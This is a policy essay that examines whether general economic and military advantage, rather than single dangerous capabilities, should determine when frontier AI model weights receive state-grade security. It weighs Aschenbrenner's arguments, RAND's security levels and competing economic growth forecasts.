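# General economic and military advantage as the test for when AI models need state-grade security

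## What the threshold is and how it would be used

A general-capability threshold is a level of overall ability, or of overall economic and military value, above which a government or developer treats an AI model as a national security asset and guards it against foreign intelligence services. It is one way to decide how well AI companies should protect their frontier models, meaning general-purpose models near the best performance of their time. Many other proposals test for one dangerous skill instead, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon.

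The argument reached a wide audience in June 2024 with *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner predicted that within a few years it would be clear that the secrets of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work, deserve the protection that the United States gives to the blueprints of its newest bombers and submarines. He wanted companies to immediately start guarding their unpublished methods for building AGI. He was much less worried about the finished models of 2024, because he thought stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would have done China little good. In September 2026, Richards and Arrington (2026) wrote in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that people now viewed advanced AI systems as strategic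 national assets, and that an important threshold had been crossed. Whether they are right depends on where the threshold is. Critics object that nobody has defined it clearly enough to base a security requirement on it, let alone to justify state intervention.

### What a thief would carry off

A company trains an AI model by adjusting a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. It then stores the weights in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable hardware.

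Theft is a concern because a model's weights are expensive to produce and cheap to copy. According to a 2024 report on protecting weights by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, published by the US research organization RAND, a developer starting from nothing needs training data, good algorithms and a great deal of computing power. Training GPT-4 took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for thousands of years, at a reported cost of $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million. A thief who has the weights still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is a much smaller piece of information than the weights. An engineer can memorize it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves.

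Those training costs now look small. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this money goes on serving customers, so neither figure is the cost of training a model.

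The cost of a model's final training run understates what a thief saves by copying the weights, because the thief also skips the experiments that came before it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. Final runs took about 23 percent of the spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but final runs took a minority of the money at all three companies.

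A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model, but cannot readily learn from the weights which methods worked, which failed, or how to build the next model. This is why Aschenbrenner saw little value in a stolen GPT-4, and why *Situational Awareness* says that algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let a developer train better models with the same resources, must be guarded separately. He worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research on its own, because the thief could use it to develop its successor.

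RAND's figure of half a cent also understates how much hardware matters. Each running copy of a model does a limited amount of work, so a state would need a great many chips to get an economy's worth of work from a stolen model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory on AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) at once. On those numbers, a state with one percent of the memory could run between 330,000 and 1.7 million agents. That would be a large workforce, but a rival with half the memory could run 50 times as many.

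A model's abilities can be copied without stealing its weights. Chinese companies have copied some of the abilities of American models by training their own models on the American models' outputs, a method called distillation, as the NSA, CISA and FBI warned in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). But a thief who takes the weights has the whole model, and the loss is permanent. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked by early 2024.

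### Two ways to call a model strategic

One way to decide which files deserve serious protection is to use a hazard threshold, a level set by a single dangerous skill. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, takes this approach throughout. Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear hazards and the Centers for Disease Control sets biosafety levels for laboratories, and each level would have its own safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. They would not take into account a model's value to the economy or its general usefulness to an army.

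The general-capability threshold counts the broad economic and military usefulness that a hazard threshold leaves out. Suppose a company trains a model that does the work of a good engineer, accountant or logistics planner for a fraction of the wage. The company has kept biology and computer intrusion out of the training so thoroughly that the model can't help with either, even if a thief strips away its safeguards. A hazard threshold may let the company guard this model like any other trade secret. But the model may need protection from the best foreign intelligence services under a general-capability threshold, because a rival state that copied it would gain a huge supply of competent staff for its factories and military. A small model that could only design toxins may need that protection under a hazard threshold but not under a general-capability threshold.

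Such a clear case may be rare. A model that writes software well will probably also be useful for breaking into software, and a capable general model may well cross a hazard threshold before anyone needs to assess its overall value. The general-capability threshold therefore changes a decision only when a model is strategically valuable but stays below the hazard thresholds, or when its overall value calls for stronger protection than its hazards do.

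There is some reason to expect stronger protection, because the likely thieves are different. A recipe for a pathogen is dangerous even in the hands of a small group with one server. General usefulness is worth most to a state, which may have the chips to run many copies of a model and has the industry and armed forces to use them. A criminal gang that stole the engineer-and-accountant model would gain little more than skilled office help. The general argument therefore implies defending against states, which are the most capable attackers and the most expensive to keep out.

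Aschenbrenner made both kinds of argument within a few paragraphs of *Situational Awareness*. His hazard argument was that stolen superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could spread new weapons of mass destruction to rogue states. He also argued that theft could wipe out the American lead over China, and Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, quotes his claim that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain "a decisive economic and military advantage". A hazard threshold is enough unless the argument about advantage holds independently of the one about weapons.

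People who argue from general advantage tend to place the threshold at or near AGI. Kannegieter takes Aschenbrenner's AGI to mean AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level, but other definitions cover a wider or narrower range of tasks. Kannegieter also objected to measuring models and people on one scale, as Aschenbrenner did when he compared GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, since models do some things far better than a teenager and fail at others that a teenager finds easy. The failures he listed in 2024, such as arithmetic with long numbers, are no longer good evidence of what AI can do. Uneven ability still makes it hard to call a model "near" AGI, because it may reach the human level in one kind of work and fall well short of it in another.

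### Whom the security has to stop

RAND's report also supplies a vocabulary for the strength of protection. It defines five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level should be able to stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 stops most professional but opportunistic attacks, such as a capable hacker group makes on a target of low priority.
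- SL3 stops criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist organizations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than a hundred of them a year.
- SL5 stops most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

"Stops" is shorthand for RAND's more cautious wording. RAND says that a system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the relevant attacks, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this. State-grade security means roughly SL4 and SL5, and in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

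A general-capability threshold would matter most at the step from SL3 to SL4. A company has commercial reasons to keep out criminals and dishonest staff, but much weaker reasons to pay for keeping out a foreign intelligence service, particularly if its competitors do not. Aschenbrenner described this as a tragedy of the commons, in which a security measure that slows research by 10 percent may hurt a company that adopts it alone but benefit the country if every company adopts it.

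RAND's security levels link security measures to their likely results, but RAND left it to others to decide what result a given model needs. The threshold is meant to provide that decision through a rule such as "hold any model above this line at SL4".

### From an argument to a rule

An official who wants to write that instruction has to take the steps in order, because each depends on the one before. First, she states the argument precisely enough that evidence could count against it. "Near-AGI models will change the balance between states" is too loose, because it doesn't specify which models or how large a change. Then she checks the premises by asking whether such a model would bring economic and military advantage, and how much of that advantage a thief would gain by stealing the file.

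If the premises hold, using the test requires a trigger, a measurable proxy for general capability that determines when the security requirement applies, because strategic value can't be measured directly from a model. Candidates include the amount of computation used in training, results on tests of general ability or paid work, and the extent to which models have taken over AI research. The trigger must be tied to security measures and allow time to put them in place. Aschenbrenner thought that protecting weights from states would take years of preparation, in which case the trigger has to come before the model exists. The final decision is whether the state should leave the work to the companies, set requirements by law, or take a direct part in the protection.

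American officials may soon face decisions of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals under consideration in Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The power to block dangerous models fits a hazard threshold. But the draft SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three, would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing center require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the inputs used to develop them. A limit on capabilities requires some measure of general capability.

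A threshold is usable if two officials, working separately with the same model and evidence, would require the same security level from the same date. Nuclear regulation has a scale that makes such agreement possible. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* points out that nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with required safeguards, and that AI has "no common measuring stick".

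The charge of vagueness is correct for the instruction "hold any near-AGI model at SL4". It does not define AGI, so two officials could read the same evidence correctly and reach different decisions. One might take AGI to mean the automation of complex knowledge work, and order SL4 for a model that outperforms most specialists in programming and law. The other might take it to mean AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and leave the same model at SL3 because it makes elementary mistakes about what is in a photograph.

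An arbitrary rule for assigning models to SL5 could still lead different officials to the same decisions, so the trigger must also pick out the models that the argument is about. Consistency and relevance can conflict here, because the quantities that are easiest to measure may be only loosely related to economic or military advantage.

If the threshold is too high, then on Aschenbrenner's account a rival can match the results of years of work and enormous spending by stealing one file. If it is too low, the state may take drastic steps unnecessarily. Kannegieter warned that leaders who believe a contest over superintelligence is existential and imminent could justify almost anything to win it. The measures he had in mind included nationalizing AI companies, restricting the participation of foreign researchers and banning some large models. Officials who weigh these errors differently will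 want different thresholds. If the threshold is usable, they can settle that disagreement when they write the rule instead of reopening it each time a company finishes a model.

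## Stating the argument so that it can be tested

Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness* to persuade, and he scattered his case for guarding model weights across several chapters. Put in order, the case has four premises:

1. A near-AGI model raises output in almost every field, because it can do most of the thinking that people do at work and its owner can run many copies.
2. The gain extends to weapons and to AI research itself, so the model helps to build better models.
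3. A lead of months or a few years in such models gives a country a decisive advantage over its rivals.
4. A rival that steals the weights wipes out the lead.

The conclusion is that the weights need state-grade security, but it doesn't follow yet. An official could accept all four premises and still leave the weights at SL3, because she doubts that a foreign state will make a serious attempt or because she thinks the protection would cost more than it saves. The argument needs two more premises:

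5. A capable state will try hard to steal the weights, and weaker security will not stop it.
6. The expected loss from theft is greater than the cost of preventing it.

Aschenbrenner defended both in *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that once China's leaders understood what AGI would mean, American companies should expect an espionage effort backed by billions of dollars and thousands of people. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that if China made stealing a company's weights its first priority, it could probably succeed even after the company had carried out a crash security program. Aschenbrenner also thought a country would be better off doing somewhat slower research than having its results stolen.

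### The ability to do AI research

To test a premise about near-AGI models, we need to know which models it covers. Aschenbrenner said a stolen GPT-4 would do China little good, which excludes the models of 2024. A model therefore needs more than some general usefulness to count. His worst case is that China steals a model that can do AI research by itself just before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems build better successors at an accelerating pace. China could then start its own explosion even if it had been far behind. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected the explosion to lead from AGI to vastly superhuman AI in about one year.

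His threshold is therefore the automation of AI research, which is narrower than his language about economic and military dominance suggests. A model that does the work of an engineer, accountant or logistics planner would raise a country's output, but his worst case doesn't arise unless the model can also do AI research. A model that could do only AI research would meet his threshold even if it had no use in a factory. A regulator could add automating AI research to a list of hazardous abilities, next to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

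So the most alarming part of Aschenbrenner's case doesn't establish a general-capability threshold. Supporting one requires showing that a rival would gain a great deal from a stolen model even if the model did little for AI research. Aschenbrenner made such an argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of the manuscript, where he wrote that once robots could do physical work too, economies might grow by tens of percent a year and robot factories could produce enormous numbers of drones and missile interceptors. But he thought the leading economies might take up to a decade to get far ahead of the others, so a rival that lacked the model would have much of that time to develop its own.

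### How long a lead has to be

Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show that a technological lead can be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and a US-led coalition of roughly equal numbers destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. He attributed the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much.

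A lead of one to three years can amount to 20 or 30 years of military progress only if progress speeds up. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is more than ten times the usual pace. At exactly ten times, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress, and the comparison with the Gulf War works. A lead of three months is worth only two and a half years, and we can learn very little from the Gulf War about a gap that small.

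Aschenbrenner had a different reason for thinking that months could be enough. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months might separate AI at roughly the human level from AI well above it. The first country with the better system might use it to shut down its rivals' armed forces by hacking, before it had built many new weapons. He called this plausible only if the explosion was rapid, and conceded that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

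These claims need separate evidence. For a lead of years, the evidence would have to show how quickly a country can design, test and build weapons with AI's help. For a lead of months, it would have to show how much AI research speeds up once models do the work, and whether one state can disarm another by hacking.

The size of the actual lead determines which claim matters, because a thief can't erase more of a lead than exists. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released two strong models around the start of 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. If China is that far behind when someone steals the best American model, the theft moves China forward by less than a year. Even if military progress were ten times faster than usual,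 that would equal six to eight years of progress at the usual pace, far less than the gap in the Gulf War. The case for state-grade security then depends heavily on the claim about months. Aschenbrenner would answer that as AI research accelerates, the same number of months will amount to a larger gap in ability.

### Where others put the threshold

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up a version of the argument in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a priority rating from the defense secretary for the supplies the project would need. These measures would help the United States get AGI first but would not stop anyone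 from stealing it.

The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equals people in every domain meets the first description but not the second, which sounds more like superintelligence. If security requirements depended on the second description, they would take effect very late. A model could outperform every living weapons designer and AI researcher and still not meet it because good proofreaders were better at proofreading.

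The Commission's reason for wanting to be first was also much broader than AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, argues that the country that leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power and collect economic benefits far into the century. The chapter covers quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI. Its reasoning, if sound, supports leading in all four and does not explain why AGI in particular deserves a Manhattan Project. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover" on AGI, which repeats the premise about lead time without specifying how long the lead would be.

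Amodei's threshold is lower and more detailed. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described what he called "powerful AI". According to Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, he expected it to compress a century of scientific progress into about a decade and perhaps to secure the long-term dominance of Western democracies. That pace of progress is close to the tenfold speed that Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison requires, though Amodei applied it to science in general.

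In his January 2025 essay, Amodei treated AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" as the important level. He thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. If the United States and its allies were the only ones able to get that many, only they would have such models, and there was "at least the possibility" that they could make a temporary lead last, because AI systems can help to make smarter AI systems. If China got the chips too, both sides would have powerful AI, and China might still pull ahead by directing more of its talent and capital to military uses. This second case fits poorly with the premise about lead time, because China would pull ahead without ever having led in AI.

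Amodei called well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips. He did not discuss what would happen if China stole a finished model, so an official who uses his argument to justify guarding model weights has to add a premise about the consequences of theft.

Three months later his company was less cautious. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a submission to the Commerce Department in support of wider controls on chip exports, stated that the first nation to develop powerful AI "will gain a decisive strategic advantage". The possibility had become a prediction, and the submission gave no new argument for the change. It did give the most checkable description of the threshold in any of these documents. Powerful AI would:

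- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines;
- use every interface that a person doing digital work can use;
- work through complex tasks by itself for hours, days or even weeks;
- control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

An evaluator could test for each of these separately. But a model may acquire them years apart, and Anthropic did not say whether a model with three of the four already brings the advantage. An AI that surpasses Nobel laureates in mathematics but can't run a laboratory might transform AI research and do little for weapons production. Anthropic also asked the government to restrict exports of "certain model weights" but did not say which, although it did specify how many chips a buyer in some countries could order without a license.

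Amodei repeated his definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, using it to describe the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported Amodei's view that AI of this kind might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

Other statements are weaker. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December that American military and economic leadership "may turn on" winning at the AI frontier. An OpenAI paper on international security focuses on AI that speeds up scientific discovery, improves strategic planning and helps governments understand events. This is the claim about general usefulness applied to the work of a state, and it can be true even if no country ever gains a decisive advantage.

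### Whether the advantage has to be decisive

"Decisive" is the strongest word in the argument, and it often goes unexamined. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, observes that much AI policy work seems to assume such an advantage without naming it, and traces much of that assumption to Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner had an extreme advantage in mind. He thought a country with a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence could destroy a rival's military power without heavy losses, and probably its nuclear deterrent too. The Commission's phrase about tipping the balance of power could describe a much smaller advantage.

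A technology can warrant state-grade security without giving its owner an advantage of either size. For example, Aschenbrenner used the plans for the B-21 bomber as a standard for guarding AGI secrets. The B-21 is a stealth aircraft, and he also named stealth as a technology in which a country can fall behind and make up for it with strengths elsewhere. The United States guards the bomber's plans because losing them would be damaging, and it has never had to show that the bomber would win a war on its own.

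The same reasoning can apply to a model. Suppose that protecting it for its useful life costs $5 billion, and that its theft would cost the country $200 billion in lost commercial and military advantage. The protection is worth buying if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 2.5 percentage points. Both figures are invented, and the second would be very hard to estimate, but the calculation does not depend on whether the advantage is decisive.

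This makes the argument for security easier to defend, because it would hold even if the claims about months and nuclear deterrents were wrong. It also lowers the threshold. A model well short of AGI might be worth $200 billion to a rival, so "near-AGI" would no longer be the right threshold, and officials would need to estimate a model's value directly or find something that tracks it. The more drastic proposals still depend on the claim of decisive advantage, because a Manhattan Project for AGI makes much less sense if coming second is a disadvantage but not a decisive one.

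### How Aschenbrenner's forecasts have fared

Several of the premises are forecasts, and Aschenbrenner attached dates to some of them. He had a financial interest in the thesis because he was raising millions of dollars at the time for an investment fund built on it, as Kannegieter noted in Lawfare. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of the dated predictions, Dubach finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

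The technical predictions have been largely accurate so far. Aschenbrenner expected the next advances to come from methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, because companies would run short of internet text. Three months after he wrote this, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained this way to reason step by step before answering. He also expected a vast industrial build-out. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Commission, reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of AI-related capital investments in 2025. His most important date, AGI by about 2027, has not yet passed.

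Aschenbrenner's prediction about the gap between countries was less accurate. He wrote that a few American companies would pull far ahead of their Chinese competitors and of open models, whose weights anyone can download, unless the American companies leaked their methods. But Luong reports that the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025, although the best American models kept a slight lead. In January 2026 the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 equaled OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one widely used index of general ability, at a quarter of the price. Chinese companies caught up this far with much less computing. By Luong's figures, the largest American training run of 2025 used about 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one.

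The word "unless" makes this prediction hard to score. Aschenbrenner also forecast that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026, and such a leak would explain why the gap narrowed. China did obtain the most important new method of the period. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, about four months after o1-preview, and Amodei judged that it essentially replicated OpenAI's work. But he credited DeepSeek's talented engineers, and Luong points to experiments that Chinese companies ran because they were short of chips. Espionage may also have helped, and a successful theft would leave little public trace.

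If Chinese companies can catch up this quickly on their own, stealing model weights would erase less of the American lead than Aschenbrenner supposed, and protecting them would preserve less of it. Amodei did not expect Chinese companies to keep pace. He wrote in January 2025 that several companies could produce good reasoning models only because the method was new and still cheap, and that this would soon change. The narrowing that Luong describes is evidence against Amodei's prediction too, at least for 2025.

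Aschenbrenner expected alarm in Washington to bring a security crackdown and some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. That deadline has not passed, but Dubach finds that commercial deals and looser export controls conflict with the security response Aschenbrenner predicted.

The record is a reason to take Aschenbrenner's date for AGI seriously, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim that a lead in AI will be decisive, because nothing so far has tested that claim.

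### Which premises evidence can settle

Most of the premises are empirical, meaning that people with different politics could agree on what evidence would count against them. The premise about lead time is partly a matter of definition, and the premise about cost is a judgment.

| Premise | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-AGI models raise output in almost every field | Empirical | Businesses use such models widely and output hardly grows |
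| The gain extends to weapons and AI research | Empirical | AI speeds up design, but testing, factories or chips hold back the results |
| A lead of months or years is decisive | Empirical once someone defines "decisive" | The leader can't coerce its rivals or outgrow them by much |
| Theft wipes out the lead | Empirical | The thief can't run the model at scale, or rivals catch up without stealing |
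| A capable state will try, and weaker security will fail | Empirical, but much of the evidence is secret | SL3 security defeats serious attempts by states |
| The loss outweighs the cost of protection | Judgment, based on estimates | Protection slows research so much that the lead disappears anyway |

Officials must also decide how much evidence to demand before they act. They can't wait for all of these answers, because the best evidence about what a near-AGI model does for an economy or an army will come from using one, and by then a thief may have copied it. If state-grade security takes years to prepare, as Aschenbrenner believed, officials have to order it based on forecasts. One official might act on a 10 percent chance that the premises are true, while another might want better than even odds.

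## Checking the claim of economic advantage

Economists disagree widely about the first premise, that a near-AGI model would raise output in almost every field. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists their predictions. OECD economists expected AI to add between 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, an increase that would be hard to notice in any one year. The research group Epoch AI published a figure of 30 percent, which would double an economy in less than three years. The forecasters made very different assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how quickly businesses will use it, so an official can't just take the average.

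### Multiplying tasks by savings

Many of the low estimates of productivity gains from AI come from multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI affects a tenth of the economy and makes that tenth 20 percent cheaper, the country can produce the same goods with 2 percent fewer resources.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known version of this calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20 percent of the tasks in the US economy, and assumed that using it would pay off for 23 percent of those within ten years. Based on experiments with AI tools, he estimated an average saving of 27 percent on labor, which is only part of a task's cost. He calculated a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the whole decade.

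Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI tools of 2023, which helped people write text and answer customers. An estimate for a near-AGI model needs different inputs. For Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett had GPT-4o sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do 34 percent of them from home with a computer and an internet connection. Suppose a model can do all of these tasks, businesses hand over 80 percent of them within ten years, and the labor cost of each falls by 80 percent. Both 80 percent figures are guesses.

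| | Acemoglu's inputs | A model that does remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could do or help with | 20% | 34% |
| Portion of those where businesses use it within ten years | 23% | 80% |
| **Share of the economy affected** | **4.6%** | **27%** |
| Saving on labor | 27% | 80% |
| **Saving on total cost, if labor is just over half of it** | **14%** | **43%** |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **12%** |

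The second gain is more than 15 times the first, though both come from the same formula. Adoption accounts for much of the difference. If businesses handed over only 23 percent of the remote tasks, the same model would raise productivity by about 3 percent.

Economists who kept closer to Acemoglu's inputs still got different answers. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied his framework to a wider range of occupations and estimated that AI would raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and calculated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth, compared with Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1.

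More seriously, the calculation leaves out the most important ways that AI could affect growth, an omission that *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls the calculation's biggest problem. If AI speeds up research, it can raise productivity growth year after year, even in fields where nobody uses AI. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, because it holds each task's share of the economy fixed. Those shares will change a great deal if a third of all tasks become almost free.

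### When AI replaces workers

For changes this large, Barnett used a production function, a formula that turns amounts of work into output. Let R be the amount of remote work and N the amount of in-person work, each as a multiple of today's. Output, also as a multiple of today's, is then

output = [0.34 × R^ρ + 0.66 × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ depends on how easily remote and in-person work can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. Plentiful remote work can make up for scarce in-person work when σ is well above 1, but mostly can't when σ is below 1, just as more recipes won't help a restaurant that is short of cooks.

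Barnett supposed that AI multiplies remote work (R) by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the displaced remote workers move to in-person jobs, which raises in-person work (N) by about 26 percent. With σ at 0.5, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.34/R + 0.66/N), and a hundredfold increase in remote work multiplies output by 1.9. A thousandfold increase adds almost nothing more, because in-person work limits output. If none of the displaced workers move, output rises by only about 50 percent. With σ at 10, Barnett found that output grows more than tenfold.

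He thought the high value more likely, partly because of the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet GDP fell by only 9.2 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. But as he acknowledged, the fall would also have been small if many of those people had already been doing remote tasks in an office. In that case, we learn little from the pandemic about whether remote work can replace a nurse or a roofer. His better evidence is a review of 682 estimates for skilled and unskilled labor, which found that most put the elasticity between 1 and 3, and perhaps nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias. But skilled and unskilled workers can often do each other's tasks, whereas software without a robot can't do any in-person task.

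Barnett's result is a one-time increase in output. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), the source of the 30 percent figure, adds a feedback loop. Investment in chips and research increases computing power, so AI can do more tasks and output rises. Part of that output then pays for more chips. Unlike the human workforce, which grows slowly whatever happens to the economy, the AI workforce can grow as fast as people can build and improve the hardware. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent a year.

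Rapid growth doesn't require full automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that with GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. They then added three obstacles: investors are unsure what AI will be able to do, AI developers capture only part of the value they create, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth was still 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

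Potlogea and Ho warned against taking the model's numbers literally. The default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which they called extremely unlikely, and it puts the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists simplifications that could make its growth estimates too low or too high. The model leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would speed up growth. It also doesn't distinguish mental from physical tasks, so enough computing power eventually automates bricklaying as well as bookkeeping. GATE models one world economy run by a single planner, so an official can't use it to find out which country would gain an advantage.

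### Weak links

The main objection to these forecasts is that output depends on the tasks AI can't do. A company with a model that designs a thousand promising drugs in an afternoon still has to wait for the clinical trials. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. In their model σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, so one task can limit output even if the supply of every other task is infinite.

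They applied this to US history as well as to the future. They estimated that 87 percent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines for tasks already automated. This suggests that growth comes mostly from automating new tasks, and much less from improving machines at the tasks they already do.

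Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures. In the first, AI continues the broad historical pattern of automation, and annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, and growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that the large gains won't come until AI can do the vast majority of the weak links. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that even purely digital work would still have a weak link, because someone has to check what the AI has done. If AI does 99 percent of a job and a person has to do the remaining checking, the supply of careful people limits how much work gets done.

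The two camps disagree less about weak links than they appear to. GATE also includes them, and its default setting is equivalent to a σ of about 0.6. Barnett's formula implies that, with that elasticity and no movement of workers, automating 30 percent of tasks can raise output by at most about 70 percent. An economy growing at 20 percent a year reaches that limit in three years, and AI must then take over more tasks before fast growth can resume. The forecasts differ on how soon that happens. Epoch AI ties automation to computing power, which has been growing very fast, while Jones and Tonetti tie it to the historical record. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances quickly enough.

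History is a reasonable guide to technologies that each took over a few tasks, but a worse one to a model that can learn most tasks. Still, a model that does only remote work leaves about two thirds of tasks to people, including most of what happens in a factory, hospital or building site. Barnett found that the top five tasks are all remote in only 13 percent of occupations. I expect such a model would make a country considerably richer, but would not make it grow the way the world economy does in GATE unless capable robots arrive at about the same time.

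### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Even a very productive model gives a country an advantage only if the country's businesses use it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states gain power from general-purpose technologies mainly by spreading them throughout the economy, and much less by inventing them first.

One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914. Germany was the scientific leader, and its companies dominated new industries such as synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers applied in one industry after another, from sewing machines to bicycles and cars. The United States had few chemists to match Germany's best, but its colleges turned out large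 numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, and common standards let a method developed in one industry work in the next.

Wellisz (2024), reviewing the book for the International Monetary Fund in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, draws from it the advice that, because no country can monopolize a general-purpose technology such as AI, governments should prioritize investment in training and adoption over exclusive control of the frontier. This weakens the case for state-grade security, since a rival that stole a model's weights would still lack the engineers and working practices that make them useful. It does not remove the case, because a company can secure its weights and still sell access to the model, so security need not slow adoption at home. A rival that is good at spreading technology would also gain more from the theft than its own research record suggests.

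Skilled people were scarce in Ding's cases, and a near-AGI model might supply some of the skill itself. Unlike a machine tool, which could not train mechanics, a model that can write software could connect itself to a company's records and teach the staff to use it. This might shorten a process that used to take decades.

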